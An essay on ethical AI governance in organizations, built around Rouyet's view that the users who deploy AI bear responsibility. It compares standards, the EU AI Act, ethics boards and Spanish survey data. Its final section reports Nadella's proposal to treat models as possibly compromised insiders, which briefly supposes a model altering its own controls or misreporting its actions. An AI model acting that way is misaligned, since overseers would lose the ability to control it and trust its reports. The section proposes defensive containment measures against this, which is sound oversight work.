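# Juan Ignacio Rouyet on ethical AI governance inside organizations

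## Who Juan Ignacio Rouyet is and what he argues about AI

Juan Ignacio Rouyet is a Spanish technology consultant and university teacher who writes and speaks about the ethics of artificial intelligence. He has also been president of We The Humans, a Spanish think tank that promotes public debate about AI and supports organizations that want to adopt ethical AI practices. He mainly argues that people worry about whether AI is ethical when they might do better to ask how they themselves can deal with it ethically. For a company or a public body, this raises the practical questions of who decides which AI it uses and who is responsible when the results are bad.

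AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks by which an organization decides which AI it uses, how it uses it, and who answers for the results. IT governance is the broader system by which an organization's leaders direct and control its use of all information technology. Management means planning and running that technology within the direction those leaders have set.

Suppose a town hall wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about local taxes. The mayor and senior officials handle IT governance by deciding how much the town will spend on technology, which risks it will accept and who may approve a new system. The IT department then handles management by comparing products, connecting one to the town's website and repairing it when it fails. AI governance covers the decisions specific to the chatbot: whether it may discuss a resident's own tax debt or only the general rules,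 who checks a sample of its answers, and who puts things right if it gives someone the wrong deadline. In a small town hall the same three people may do all of this, and the labels then matter less than whether someone has made each decision.

### Career and We The Humans

Rouyet has a doctorate in computer science and telecommunications engineering. In April 2021 he was director of delivery at the technology consultancy Quint and directed the master's degree in technological entrepreneurship at the Universidad Internacional de La Rioja (UNIR). He also wrote for the magazine Digital Biz and was already president of We The Humans. These details come from DES's *Juan Ignacio Rouyet* (2021), a first-person profile on a technology trade fair's website. In it he calls himself "first and foremost a digital humanist" and warns that if people do not think about what they want from technology, machines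 will do the thinking for them.

The biography published with Rouyet's talk *Estupidez artificial* (2023) lists him at the same four places, but omits his job titles at Quint and UNIR and adds the international affairs magazine esglobal to the outlets he writes for. He helped customers at Quint "get along with technology" and guided students at UNIR towards sustainable and ethical entrepreneurship. The record of these posts is firm for 2021 and 2023, but whether he still holds any of them in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

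Rouyet's argument about AI ethics starts with the organizations that buy AI rather than the laboratories that build it. His day job may partly explain this, since a consultant who delivers technology projects probably encounters AI more often at clients than in laboratories.

The clearest account of We The Humans comes from a partner, the French school aivancity in Paris-Cachan. According to aivancity's *We The Humans*, the think tank promotes social debate on "the use and proper development of AI" and supports organizations in developing and adopting AI ethics. The partnership provides for international collaboration towards trustworthy and responsible AI. The description is undated and very short, and it gives no client, method or result. The support could be training, a written code of conduct, advice on particular systems or something else. Promoting public debate is very different from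 building a working approval process, so the description is little help in judging the think tank as a guide to governance.

The available sources on Rouyet's views are mostly short texts: two profiles, the summary of a talk, the partner's description and a newspaper article with a few of his remarks. They give his positions and some vivid examples but few of his reasons, and none sets out a full framework for governing AI inside an organization. His columns for Digital Biz and esglobal may well go further.

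### The argument of "Estupidez artificial"

Rouyet gave the twelve-minute talk, whose title means "Artificial stupidity", at TEDxUNebrija, an independently organized event in the TED format. In its published summary, he says we worry about whether AI is ethical because it seems to be like us, and suggests that perhaps we should think about how we can be ethical with AI.

Rouyet's Spanish summary uses two related verbs, *preocuparse* (to worry about something) and *ocuparse* (to take charge of it), whose connection is lost in English. He is asking his audience to move from worrying about what the machine is like to doing the work that people can do themselves. He also writes "perhaps", so he is suggesting a change of emphasis rather than proving that the ethics of machines does not matter.

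Rouyet's argument depends on an unstated premise that the resemblance between AI and people is misleading in some way. Otherwise, it would be quite reasonable to ask of an AI what we ask of a person. The Ecuadorian newspaper El Comercio reported a remark of his that helps explain this premise. He was discussing "The Next Rembrandt", a portrait that an AI system produced in the Dutch painter's style after learning the patterns in his work. "The AI was not creative," Rouyet said; "it painted what they told it." If that holds for AI in general, then it is a category mistake to look for virtue or guilt in the machine, and we should question the people who gave the instructions.

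The argument moves responsibility from the AI system to the people who decide how to use it. Suppose the town hall's chatbot tells a resident that a tax payment is due in June when it was due in May. Asking whether the chatbot behaved ethically is of little use, since nobody can call it to account or make it compensate the resident. It is more useful to ask whether officials were right to put the chatbot between residents and the tax office with nobody checking its answers, because the officials who approved this could have decided otherwise and can still change it.

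Neither the 2021 profile nor the biography accompanying the talk mentions a book of the same title. One may exist, but going by these two pages, the talk is the only source for the argument.

### Designers and suppliers

The obvious objection is that users decide only part of what an AI system does. Its designers choose the data, the objective and the tests, and a supplier can fix its behaviour long before any customer sees it. Several writers in the same Spanish-speaking debate start from this point. In *¿Ética para máquinas?*, the quantum physicist José Ignacio Latorre (2026) argues emphatically that there should be ethics for machines. He says a society with advanced AI risks surrendering its moral principles to biased interests coded into programs that most people do not understand. The philosopher Ignacio del Carril, whose views Garcia Taboada (2026) reports in *Biases and ethics in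 artificial intelligence*, holds that AI systems are not neutral because they carry the biases of their makers and training data. He finds this most worrying where the systems help to make decisions about people, as in health care and finance.

A UIC Barcelona page about the symposium speaker Gabriel Fernández Borsot goes further and centers on a question that Rouyet sets aside: how can we ensure that AI behaves ethically? It distinguishes functional intelligence, the ability to achieve objectives, from the ability to understand and apply values. AI already surpasses people in functional intelligence, and some developers are trying to build systems that surpass everyone in it before anyone knows how to ensure that AI can understand and apply values. If this is right, careful users will not be enough, because the danger lies partly in what the developers have built.

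Pedro Meseguer, an AI researcher at Spain's national research council, takes a similar view to Rouyet's. He told El Comercio that AI can be neutral, like any other technology.

The same newspaper article describes an application that interpreted a picture of two black people as a picture of two apes. The person who supplied the photograph had done nothing wrong and could not have prevented the result. The fault lay in how the developers had trained and tested the software. This example contradicts a strong reading of Rouyet's thesis, on which only the users' ethics matter.

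A weaker reading of Rouyet's claim still holds. An organization that adopts such an application without testing it on pictures of the people it serves, or keeps using it after the first complaint, has made an ethical choice of its own, and the supplier's fault does not excuse it. Rouyet probably means something like this, since his think tank's remit covers the "proper development" of AI as well as its use, and "they" in his remark about the Rembrandt portrait referred to the people who built the system. The summary of the talk does not make clear whom he includes in "we". If he means designers, suppliers, buyers and operators, he and Latorre are closer than their titles suggest. Latorre predicts that people will blame the AI when a decision turns out to be wrong, and Rouyet's change of question would prevent that evasion.

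Dividing responsibility seems more defensible than moving it from one party to another. The jurist Danesi (2025) calls for shared responsibility and transparent audits of algorithms in *Reescribir las reglas colectivas en la era de la ‘algocracia’*. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes a similar approach. It imposes obligations both for putting AI systems on the European market and for deploying them, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *Spain makes progress on AI regulation* (2026). In May 2026 the Spanish government sent parliament a draft law to adapt the Act to national law. The draft sets duties for AI providers and requires human oversight, as Digital Watch reported in *Spain approves draft law adapting the EU AI Act into national legislation*. Human oversight means arrangements that let a competent person understand, override or stop a system.

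Rouyet's question is a sound starting point for an organization that buys its AI, though it doesn't cover the supplier's side. The town hall cannot retrain its supplier's model, but it can ask how the supplier tested it, run its own trial, refuse to buy it, or switch it off. The Act also gives deployers (organizations that use an AI system under their own authority) their own duties.

### Privacy, inequality and the EU's four risk levels

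Rouyet's undated remarks in El Comercio probably appeared between autumn 2022 and early 2024. The article treats the AI Act as a proposal and mentions a price of about $20,000 for Tesla's humanoid robot, a figure Elon Musk gave in autumn 2022. In it, Rouyet calls AI "very powerful" because it identifies patterns and learns, and he thinks its uses are unlimited and "unsuspected". Unsuspected uses are a problem for an ethics of use, because people can hardly take responsibility for them in advance unless they also keep watching a system after adopting it.

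Rouyet uses the web browser as an example of how AI affects privacy. It looks harmless, but it can analyse data about someone's personality and work out, for instance, whether that person goes more often to bookshops or to bars. Rouyet thinks this directly affects the person's freedom and privacy. Here the ethics of use has to apply to the company that analyses the data, because it is using AI on the person browsing. In the same article, Meseguer looks to legislation for clear rules, binding on technology companies, about how applications treat the personal data they collect.

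Rouyet expects the inequality that new technologies cause to keep growing. He asks whether Mark Zuckerberg is thinking of bringing the metaverse, Meta's project for shared virtual worlds, to Sierra Leone, and whether Tesla also intends its robot for the Ethiopian market. The questions are rhetorical and he gives no figures, but they raise the issue of who gets access at all, which a review of bias or privacy can miss. For example, a town hall that closes its tax counter once its chatbot works creates an access problem for people who can't use the chatbot, even if every answer is correct.

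He also described the European Commission's plan to regulate AI by four levels of risk. Minimal-risk uses face almost no new obligations. Limited-risk uses mainly face transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. High-risk uses face strict requirements, and uses that pose an unacceptable risk are banned. According to the newspaper, Rouyet's example of a banned use was a government using AI to know a citizen better. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and Rouyet may have been more precise.

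Taken literally, the example is much broader than the law. Article 5 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, prohibits specific practices, including harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, indiscriminately scraping images to build facial recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow exceptions. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, the date that Agent Liability, an unsigned guide for businesses in Spain, also gives.

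The banned practice closest to Rouyet's example is social scoring. The Act forbids rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from. The Commission's 2021 proposal aimed this ban at public authorities and those acting for them, which fits his mention of a government, but the final text also covers private companies. Quite possibly he was describing this ban and the newspaper shortened his description.

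The difference matters for public bodies. A town hall that uses AI to assess whether a family qualifies for an essential welfare benefit does get to know a citizen better, but the Act generally classes that use as high-risk and permits it under conditions. The same town hall would break the law if it scored residents on their social media posts and refused parking permits to those with low scores. An official who relied on the newspaper's phrase would give up the welfare system's AI needlessly, and might never notice that the ban on reading employees' emotions applies to the town hall as an employer.

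## Setting up AI governance: from IT governance to named roles

No known text by Rouyet sets out roles, committees or steps for organizations, so the procedure below comes from practice in technology consulting, his profession, rather than from him. He asks how people can be ethical with AI. Answering that inside an organization requires some such procedure, because dozens of employees, several managers and at least one supplier are involved, and each can reasonably assume that someone else is checking.

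### Evaluate, direct and monitor

IT governance addressed this problem long before generative AI. ISO/IEC 38500, an international standard first published in 2008, gives an organization's leaders three tasks. They evaluate the organization's current and possible uses of technology, including suppliers' proposals. They direct that use by setting policies and plans and assigning responsibility for them. They monitor whether results match the plans and staff follow the policies, and use what they learn in the next evaluation.

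In the town hall, senior officials might evaluate whether a tax chatbot would shorten the queues. They direct the head of the tax office to launch it for general questions only, and they review its wrong answers every quarter. If complaints double, they evaluate it again. Each organization chooses how to apply the standard, and none can be certified for following it.

COBIT, a framework from the professional association ISACA, is far more detailed. Its 2019 edition has 40 objectives. Five belong to governance and come under the same three verbs, while the other 35 belong to management and cover planning, building or buying, running and checking. Both governance and management include monitoring, which can confuse newcomers. The IT manager monitors whether the chatbot is working, while the leaders monitor whether it is worth having and whether they can trust the manager's reports. Without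 that separation, the people who run a system also judge whether it runs well. COBIT's more than 1,200 activities are far too many for a small town hall, but it can still keep the two roles separate.

### What AI changes

Ordinary tax software applies the same rule until a programmer changes it, but a system that has learned from data can start producing worse results because the people it deals with have changed or because the supplier has replaced the underlying model. In La Marea's *Hasta qué punto necesitamos o queremos usar algoritmos para cambiar el mundo* (2021), Lorena Jaume-Palasí, founder of The Ethical Tech Society, compares such a system to a motorway, which needs care after it is built. She adds that bias can also arise in use, for instance when people try to evade the algorithm. An organization can therefore learn little from a good test before launch about how the system will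 perform in its second year.

A second difficulty is that averages can hide errors that fall unevenly on different groups. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, 900 from native speakers and 100 from recent immigrants, and gets 950 right. If 27 of the 50 errors affect native speakers and 23 affect immigrants, the error rates are 3% and 23%, a difference that doesn't appear in a report of "95% accuracy".

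The supplier often holds the training data and test results, and sometimes the logs, that would reveal such problems. *Study on AI Governance* (2025), a guide from ISMS Forum, Spain's information security association, says organizations will very likely rely on external models and services. It advises them to clarify who is responsible for what and to require sufficient assurances from the supplier. Organizations should do this before signing, while they can still choose another supplier.

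Two newer standards address these differences. ISO/IEC 38507, from 2022, applies the older governance standard to AI and is written for an organization's governing body. It distinguishes AI from other IT by its automated decisions, problem-solving from data and adaptive behaviour. Leaders remain accountable for the decisions they hand to an AI system, so they may have to limit what the system can decide and find people who know enough to supervise it.

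ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard. It requires an organization to have an AI policy, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews, and to assess how its systems affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organization has to justify which ones it uses and which it leaves out. Unlike ISO/IEC 38500, the standard offers certification. A certificate is good evidence that auditors found a management system in place, but it can't show that a particular model treats men and women alike. AENOR, a Spanish certification body, therefore overstates its value when it says on its service page, *Artificial Intelligence Management*, that the certificate "ensures transparency and accountability".

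Consultancies in Rouyet's line of work have begun to get certified. SEIDOR (2026), a technology consultancy based in Barcelona, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in February and said the certificate would help it bring AI governance models to client projects. It may well help, but it covers only the consultancy, so clients still have to appoint their own people.

### From the inventory to the complaints desk

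The practical work starts with listing the AI systems in use and deciding how far the list should reach. In an ISMS Forum survey, 62.7% of companies in 2024 were using generative AI or planned to do so soon, up from 48.89% a year earlier. Some of this use never passes through a purchasing department, as when an employee pastes a resident's letter into a public chatbot or an update adds an AI feature to the payroll software. The usual mistake is to list only the official AI projects. ISMS Forum recommends monitoring for "shadow AI", the unauthorized use of public systems, and making an informed decision to block, adopt or integrate such tools. Staff will probably disclose more AI use if the first survey carries no threat of punishment.

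The next step is to assess the risk of each system. KPMG's *10 pasos para crear un modelo de gobierno de la IA* (2024) explains that legal duties depend on the system's risk category and on the organization's role, such as provider, deployer or distributor. People often classify the product when they should classify its use. The same ranking software may be harmless for sorting press cuttings but high-risk for sorting job applicants. The organization's role can also change. Under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, takes on the provider's duties.

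Each system then needs an accountable owner, the named person who answers for its results whoever built or operates it. The choice is usually between a technology executive and the head of the service that uses the system. ISMS Forum's guide has a matrix that distinguishes the people who carry out a task from the one person who makes the final decision and answers for it:

| Task | Who answers for it | Who carries it out |
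|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Nobody marked | Chief AI officer |
| Technical architecture | Chief information officer | Chief AI officer, technical teams |
| Security risk assessment | Chief information security officer | Information security team |
| Regulatory compliance | Data protection officer | Legal and compliance |
| Governance of training data | Chief data officer | Technical teams |
| Building and introducing models | Chief AI officer | Technical teams |
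| Ethical and social impact assessment | Chief AI officer | Legal and compliance |

The matrix is a useful start, but an organization that copied it unchanged would have trouble. It makes nobody accountable for the strategy. It makes the chief AI officer accountable both for introducing a model and for assessing its ethical impact, which gives that officer a reason to be lenient in the assessment. It also gives the data protection officer the final decision on compliance, which is hard to reconcile with EU data protection law, under which that officer advises and monitors and must not have conflicting duties. Its most important omission is the head of the service. Someone in charge of a tax office or a training programme knows how a wrong answer affects a resident and can change the procedure around the software. That person is usually the better owner, with support from the technology executives.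 Organizations often make the mistake of naming a committee or department instead, which lets each member shift responsibility to the others.

An AI ethics committee can have the power to block systems or only to advise on them. CCA Law, a law firm, notes that such committees vary in form, powers and membership, and thinks they matter most in large companies and in organizations that work with high-risk AI. An advisory committee is quick to set up but easy to ignore. One that can block systems has more influence, but it may slow projects down, and a system's owner may start to treat its approval as a transfer of responsibility. A reasonable compromise is to let the committee advise on most systems and veto high-risk ones, and to let the organization's leaders overrule a veto only in writing. Timing often matters more than formal powers, because a committee that first sees a system after the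 contract is signed will find it very hard to reject it.

Human oversight also comes in degrees. A person can review every decision, review a sample, or watch the overall results and step in when something looks wrong. Reviewing everything often fails, even though it seems safest. An official who has seven hours to check 1,000 applications can spend about 25 seconds on each, and will mostly agree with the software. A careful review of 50 would probably find more errors. Whoever oversees the system needs training, time, permission to disagree, and instructions for switching it off.

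Monitoring means deciding in advance what to measure, how often, and which results require someone to act. ISMS Forum warns that without measurable data, policies and principles "remain declarative". But many organizations do collect data, and the more common failure may be that a dashboard has no alert threshold, or that no particular person receives the alert. The measures should include results for different groups, as the 95% example shows. This can be difficult because an organization may not hold data on ethnicity or disability and may need a legal basis to collect it.

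Complaints come last in the sequence, but the organization needs a route for them from the first day. It can create a special channel for AI or use its existing complaints desk. The existing desk is usually better, since people often don't know that an AI system affected their case, but it fails when its staff can't see the system's records or change the outcome. Complaints are also a cheap way to monitor the system, since ten similar ones in a month may reveal a fault that doesn't show on the dashboard.

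### Public bodies and the Basque strategy

For public bodies, the AI Act turns much of this into law. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must check that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority.

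Public authorities must also generally register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database. Before first using the system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights, including who could be harmed and what the authority would do about it. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in it.

Some of the dates for these duties are unsettled. A duty to promote AI literacy among staff took effect in February 2025, together with the bans. As adopted in 2024, the Act set a deadline of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk duties and gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 for systems they already used. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the duties for uses such as education, employment and public benefits to 2 December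 2027 at the latest. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has promised to update its non-binding *Guía de gestión de riesgos* once the Omnibus is approved. It is unconfirmed whether the later date is now law, so a public body should check the current text of the Act before planning around either date. Delaying the inventory would be unwise in any case, because a body can't tell whether it is breaking the bans unless it knows which systems it has.

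The Basque regional government (Gobierno Vasco) is trying to organize AI governance for its whole public sector. Its *Estrategia de Gobierno de la Inteligencia Artificial del Sector Público*, which dates from 2025 or later, has a list of operating principles with 37 entries, four of them repeated under two headings. Many are familiar, such as fairness, privacy and reliability. Some are more specific to the region, such as the principle that AI systems should help advance the Basque language and equality between women and men, beyond what the law requires.

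The principles on accountability are the strongest part. People should be able to contest decisions made by AI systems and by the staff who operate them, and to get compensation when a system harms them unfairly. Systems that affect fundamental rights must be open to independent audit, and the government intends to publish audit and evaluation results as a general rule. Officials must document how they balanced conflicting values, and if they can't find an acceptable balance, they should not go ahead with the system as planned. Few ethics documents contain such a plain instruction to stop, and it would give a committee with blocking power clear grounds to block a system.

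The strategy also provides for a map of roles, a common process for receiving and prioritizing AI projects, and policies on risk, project life cycles, technology supply and data protection. EJIE, the Basque government's IT company, acts as technology manager and supplies public bodies with shared services. In ISO/IEC 38500 terms, this centralizes part of management. It could help small bodies that lack the expertise or bargaining power to question a supplier. But they might also assume that EJIE is accountable for whatever it provides, so each body still needs an accountable owner for its own use of those services.

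### An illustration: the training shortlist

In this illustration with invented figures, a town council offers vocational training and uses a supplier's AI system to shortlist applicants. The system shortlists 300 of 600 men and 140 of 400 women. These rates are 50% and 35%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70. Under the council's internal rule, someone must investigate if the ratio falls below 0.80. If the men's rate stayed the same, 160 women would have to be shortlisted to reach 0.80, 20 more than the system chose. If the shortlist can't grow beyond 440 people, the closest split that reaches 0.80 is 154 women and 286 men.

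The 0.80 figure resembles the "four-fifths rule" in US hiring guidelines. It has no special status in EU law, and a council with a ratio of 0.82 could still be discriminating. It is useful because the council chose it beforehand, so nobody can see the result and then argue that 0.70 is close enough.

An analyst in the training service notices the gap because her instructions are to compare the rates before any letters go out. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, since a gap this large would occur about three times in a million if men and women had the same underlying chance. There could still be an innocent cause, such as more women applying for courses with few places, in which case the rates within each course might be equal. She checks the rates within each course, and the gap remains. The system gives great weight to unbroken employment, which counts against people who left work to care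 for children.

The official in charge of human oversight can pause the system that morning without calling a meeting. No letters go out, and staff preserve the rankings and logs. The council asks the supplier for test results broken down by sex, which the contract entitles the council to see. This use is probably high-risk under the AI Act, since the system helps determine access to vocational training. If so, the council may also have to notify the supervisory authority once the deployer duties apply.

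As the accountable owner, the head of the training service decides what happens to the 1,000 applications. She could have staff assess them without the ranking, which is slow, or ask the supplier to remove the employment measure and run the comparison again. Moving 20 women up the list by hand would satisfy the trigger, but it would leave the cause in place and might itself be unlawful. She chooses the staff assessment for this intake. The ethics committee has a veto over high-risk systems here, so the software stays off until the committee has seen evidence that the correction works. If she and the committee can't agree, the council's senior officials decide and record their reasons.

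The training service answers the applicants in letters that the head signs. It first explains the delay and tells them that an AI system took part in the selection. It later gives those who miss out the main reasons and the name of an official who can reconsider the decision. The service should not refer them to the supplier, because the supplier never decided who should get a place. If the letters had already gone out and the courses had begun, an apology would not be enough. The council would need to offer applicants who had wrongly lost a place something like a guaranteed place in the next intake.

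## Choosing between IT governance and other corporate approaches to AI ethics

In the training example, council officials made the decisions, could stop the system and held the evidence. An independent check would have had to come from an audit or the supervisory authority. Other corporate approaches to AI ethics divide these powers differently. Three useful comparisons are IBM's internal ethics board, a guide for company directors from IBM and the Spanish business school Esade, and the hourglass model from the University of Turku in Finland.

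### IBM's ethics board

IBM's AI ethics board dates from 2018, according to the directors' guide *Guía de Consejeros para una IA ética* (Esade Center for Corporate Governance, 2025). In late 2023, IBM described how the board worked. Concerns go first to "focal points", employees in the business units who are trained in AI ethics. They try to reduce the risk themselves and refer the case to the board if they can't. The board has members from several disciplines and reviews IBM's policies, research, products and services. A committee of senior leaders oversees it and helps set the company's strategy and tolerance for risk. Employees in a wider network promote the AI ethics principles within their teams, and a project office helps prepare the board's agendas.

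The advantage of this structure is that people who know the product can settle most cases, while the hard ones go to people less involved in selling it. IBM gives the board a decision-making process, so the board can presumably refuse a use. But IBM's account includes no example of a project the board stopped and no count of the cases it reviewed. Without those, an outsider can't tell whether the board restrains the company or mainly advises it.

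By 2025 IBM had also combined ethics reviews, privacy checks and data-use requests into one internal program. This is probably more effective than a separate ethics form, since a team that needs permission to use data can't easily skip the review.

### The directors' guide from Esade and IBM

Esade and IBM start with the board of directors. It approves the company's AI strategy and ethical principles, decides how much risk to accept, and checks that the most important uses are consistent with both. The executive committee proposes those uses, runs the projects, manages daily risks and reports to the board.

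The board's existing committees share the supervision of AI. The audit committee looks at data integrity and AI in financial processes, the risk committee at bias and privacy, and the sustainability committee at social effects and energy use. The committee for appointments and pay can favour candidates who know about AI ethics. It can also link executives' pay to ethical measures, which would get their attention but also give them a reason to choose measures that are easy to meet.

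For evidence, the guide recommends an inventory of every AI system the company buys or builds, recording each system's purpose, who is responsible for it, where its data came from and how the company audits it. Contracts should hold suppliers responsible for how their models perform.

Directors also have a personal reason to take part. The business judgment rule, a legal doctrine, protects them from personal liability for decisions made in good faith and with adequate information. Esade and IBM argue that a director who refuses to learn the basics of AI could lose this protection. They cite no ruling, so this is best read as a warning. In an article published a month after the guide, Mario Lara and Nestor U. Salcedo of the Esade Center for Corporate Governance go further and argue that the board cannot delegate AI governance. Ethics committees can help, but AI ethics may become cosmetic without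 the board's direct involvement.

However, many boards aren't ready to oversee AI. In a survey the guide cites, 79% of directors said their boards had limited, minimal or no knowledge of AI, and 46% said AI was not on the agenda. Boards also meet too rarely to supervise a running system. They can decide whether the company should use AI to rank job applicants, but they won't notice between meetings that the ranking has gone wrong. The guide raises the possibility of a separate board committee for AI ethics, but says this is hardly viable in Spain today.

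Three of the six contributors named in the guide work for IBM Consulting or one of its units. Since consultants also helped write the advice for boards, Rouyet's professional background is not unusual.

### The hourglass model

*Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) presents AI governance as an hourglass. It starts at the top with outside demands from laws, ethical guidelines and groups such as customers and investors. The organization, in the narrow middle, turns those demands into a strategy, a set of values and a limit on risk. Developers and managers then put the rules into effect in individual AI systems, at the bottom. Information also has to travel upwards so that leaders know which systems the organization has and how well they work.

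The law requires that residents know they are talking to a machine when they use the town hall's tax chatbot. To comply, the town hall has a rule that every chatbot must open with a notice and offer a way to reach an official. The chatbot's owner tests the notice after each software update. If residents keep missing it, the owner reports this and the town hall changes the rule.

The bottom layer has 67 numbered tasks in eight groups, from registering each system to "health checks" after its launch. The three tasks that concern people require a head of AI, an owner for each system and an owner for each algorithm. Much of the governance work comes at the design stage. This suits an organization that builds AI, but a town hall that buys a finished chatbot has missed most of that stage and can influence it only through the contract.

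The researchers developed the model with companies that use AI and companies that provide AI consulting, and tested it with one large Finnish financial company. They report no measured effect on errors or complaints, and they call for case studies of how organizations govern AI in practice. They checked the model's tasks against a draft of the AI Act, so an organization should compare those tasks with the final text.

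### Which organization each approach suits

| Question | IT governance | IBM's ethics board | Esade and IBM's guide | Hourglass model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Leaders set the direction; an accountable owner decides on each system | A central board, under senior leaders | Directors set principles and limits; executives run the projects | Management sets values and limits; owners apply them |
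| Who can stop a system? | The owner or the person in charge of human oversight | Presumably the board, once a case reaches it | Directors can withhold approval; nobody has a named daily power to stop | The organization must decide which owner can |
| What evidence is there? | Inventory, risk assessments, logs and audits | Reviews of AI uses and data requests | Inventory, audits and reports to the board | Register, measurements and checks for each system |
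| Can outsiders check? | Partly, through ISO/IEC 42001 certification | IBM describes no regular way | Only if the company chooses outside auditors | People can contest results, but no task is an outside audit by name |

IBM's structure suits a large company that develops and sells AI in many business units. In a company of 40 people, the focal point would probably also be the person who receives the referred cases. The directors' guide suits companies whose board is separate from management and already has committees. The hourglass is better for organizations with technical staff who build or adapt their own systems, such as a bank that scores loan applications. It requires a lot of work, since a company that applied all 67 tasks to each of 20 systems would have 1,340 to complete, although a few, such as appointing a head of AI, need to be done only once.

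For a town hall or medium-sized company that buys its AI, IT governance is the best starting point because it names someone who can act the same day. It is weaker on the earlier question of whether to have the system at all, since leaders who evaluate technology are used to asking about cost, risk and benefit. Larger organizations can combine the approaches. A listed bank, for example, could have its directors set the limits, send disputed cases to an ethics board and use the hourglass tasks as a checklist for high-risk systems. It would then need a rule for whether the directors or the ethics board prevail when they disagree.

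### What Spanish companies do

In June 2026 Forética, a Spanish business association for sustainability, published its first barometer of responsible AI, with support from the technology consultancy NTT DATA. In *IA y Sostenibilidad*, Bergareche, de la Hoz and Zavala (2026) analysed answers from 56 organizations, 93% of them Forética members. They state that the sample isn't statistically representative of Spanish business. It probably makes Spanish business look better than it is, because companies that join a sustainability association are likely to care more than most about responsible AI.

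| Practice | Share of the 56 organizations |
|---|---|
| AI governance committee | 59% |
| Inventory of AI systems | 55% |
| Impact assessment | 46% |
| Monitoring of incidents | 38% |
| Requirements for suppliers | 29% |
| Internal or external audit | 21% |

Committees are almost three times as common as audits, so many organizations discuss AI without checking whether their rules work. Some 45% of organizations have formal policies, and another 20% are developing them. One in five has not defined who is ultimately responsible for AI. Only 4%, or about two organizations, give that responsibility to the board or a board committee, which is far from what Esade and IBM recommend. Human oversight is in place at 71% of organizations, but only 45% have measures against bias.

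These figures describe practices, and a company can adopt all of them and still treat people badly. Bergareche and colleagues state that companies which adopted AI responsibly have had fewer risks and higher returns, but their survey does not test this. The directors' guide cites an analysis in which companies with more than three digitally experienced board members had 17% higher profit margins. However, profitable companies may find it easier to recruit such people, and profit is a poor measure of fairness.

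A good test would compare wrong decisions, successful complaints or gaps between groups before and after an organization introduced a committee or management system. A regional government could introduce ethics reviews in half of its agencies first and compare them with the rest. No known study from 2025 or 2026 does this, so the case for committees and certificates still depends mostly on plausible reasoning.

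### Judgment, profit and independence

Critics of these approaches worry that procedure can replace moral judgment. Staff can fill in the risk form and keep every measurement within its limit without anyone asking whether the organization should be doing this to people at all. The directors' guide partly addresses this by separating "doing the right AI" (values and ethics) from "deploying AI well" (procedures and rules). But its account of the right AI also includes high-impact uses and return on investment, so directors can easily treat an ethical question as a commercial one.

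Defenders of procedure can reply that judgment alone is unreliable, because busy people forget to exercise it and nobody can check later what they considered. This argument is convincing if the procedure includes a point where someone can refuse a project on moral grounds, as the Basque strategy does. Esade and IBM suggest measuring success by whether principles affect decisions and whether teams feel able to question a system. A list of the projects an organization has refused or changed would be even better evidence.

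Another criticism is that consultants profit from the frameworks they recommend. IBM's account of its ethics board ends by promoting its governance software and consulting services. The directors' guide presents IBM's experience as proof that ethical governance brings business results. Its example is a personnel assistant that resolves 94% of employees' queries, which suggests that the assistant is useful but isn't evidence that it treats employees fairly.

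Consultants can fairly answer that they have seen many such projects fail and know why. Clients can also judge the advice on its merits. Keeping an inventory, for example, is a good idea whoever suggests it. The consultants' commercial interest probably leads to unnecessary committees, software and assessments more than to false advice. Clients can protect themselves by hiring one firm to design the procedure and another to audit it, and by asking which steps they could leave out.

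Internal committees also lack independence, because their members depend on the company for pay and promotion. At IBM, the senior leaders who oversee the ethics board also help set the company's strategy. Defenders of internal committees say that insiders see projects early and understand the products, and they have a point, because outsiders are easy to ignore. Axon, the US maker of Taser stun weapons, had an ethics board of outside experts that voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. In June 2022 the company announced plans for such drones in schools anyway. The board had no power to prevent the announcement, but its members made the conflict public. Nine of them resigned, and Axon halted the project amid the dispute.

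### AI models as insider risks

IT governance assumes that managers can find out why a system failed and correct it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubts that this is possible with advanced AI. He wants companies to assume that any advanced model they deploy could be compromised and to contain it from the start (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) explains that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to specific code, but nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data in the same way. Yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions.

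He proposes treating a model like a powerful employee, who may be honest but can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Companies already verify such employees' identities, limit their access and log their actions. For AI, these controls must sit outside the model so that it can't change them. No model should be the only check on its own work. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. When a system fails, the company should promptly tell those affected.

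Suppose the town hall turns its tax chatbot into an agent that can postpone payment dates. Under Nadella's principles, the town hall would limit the agent to the account of the resident it is serving, use separate software to record each change, and let the official in charge cut off its access at any moment. Much of this extends the human oversight and monitoring that IT governance already requires. The main addition is a stricter rule about evidence, since the agent's own weekly report on its actions would not be enough. Nadella also agrees that responsibility stays with the organization using the model, whatever its provider promises.

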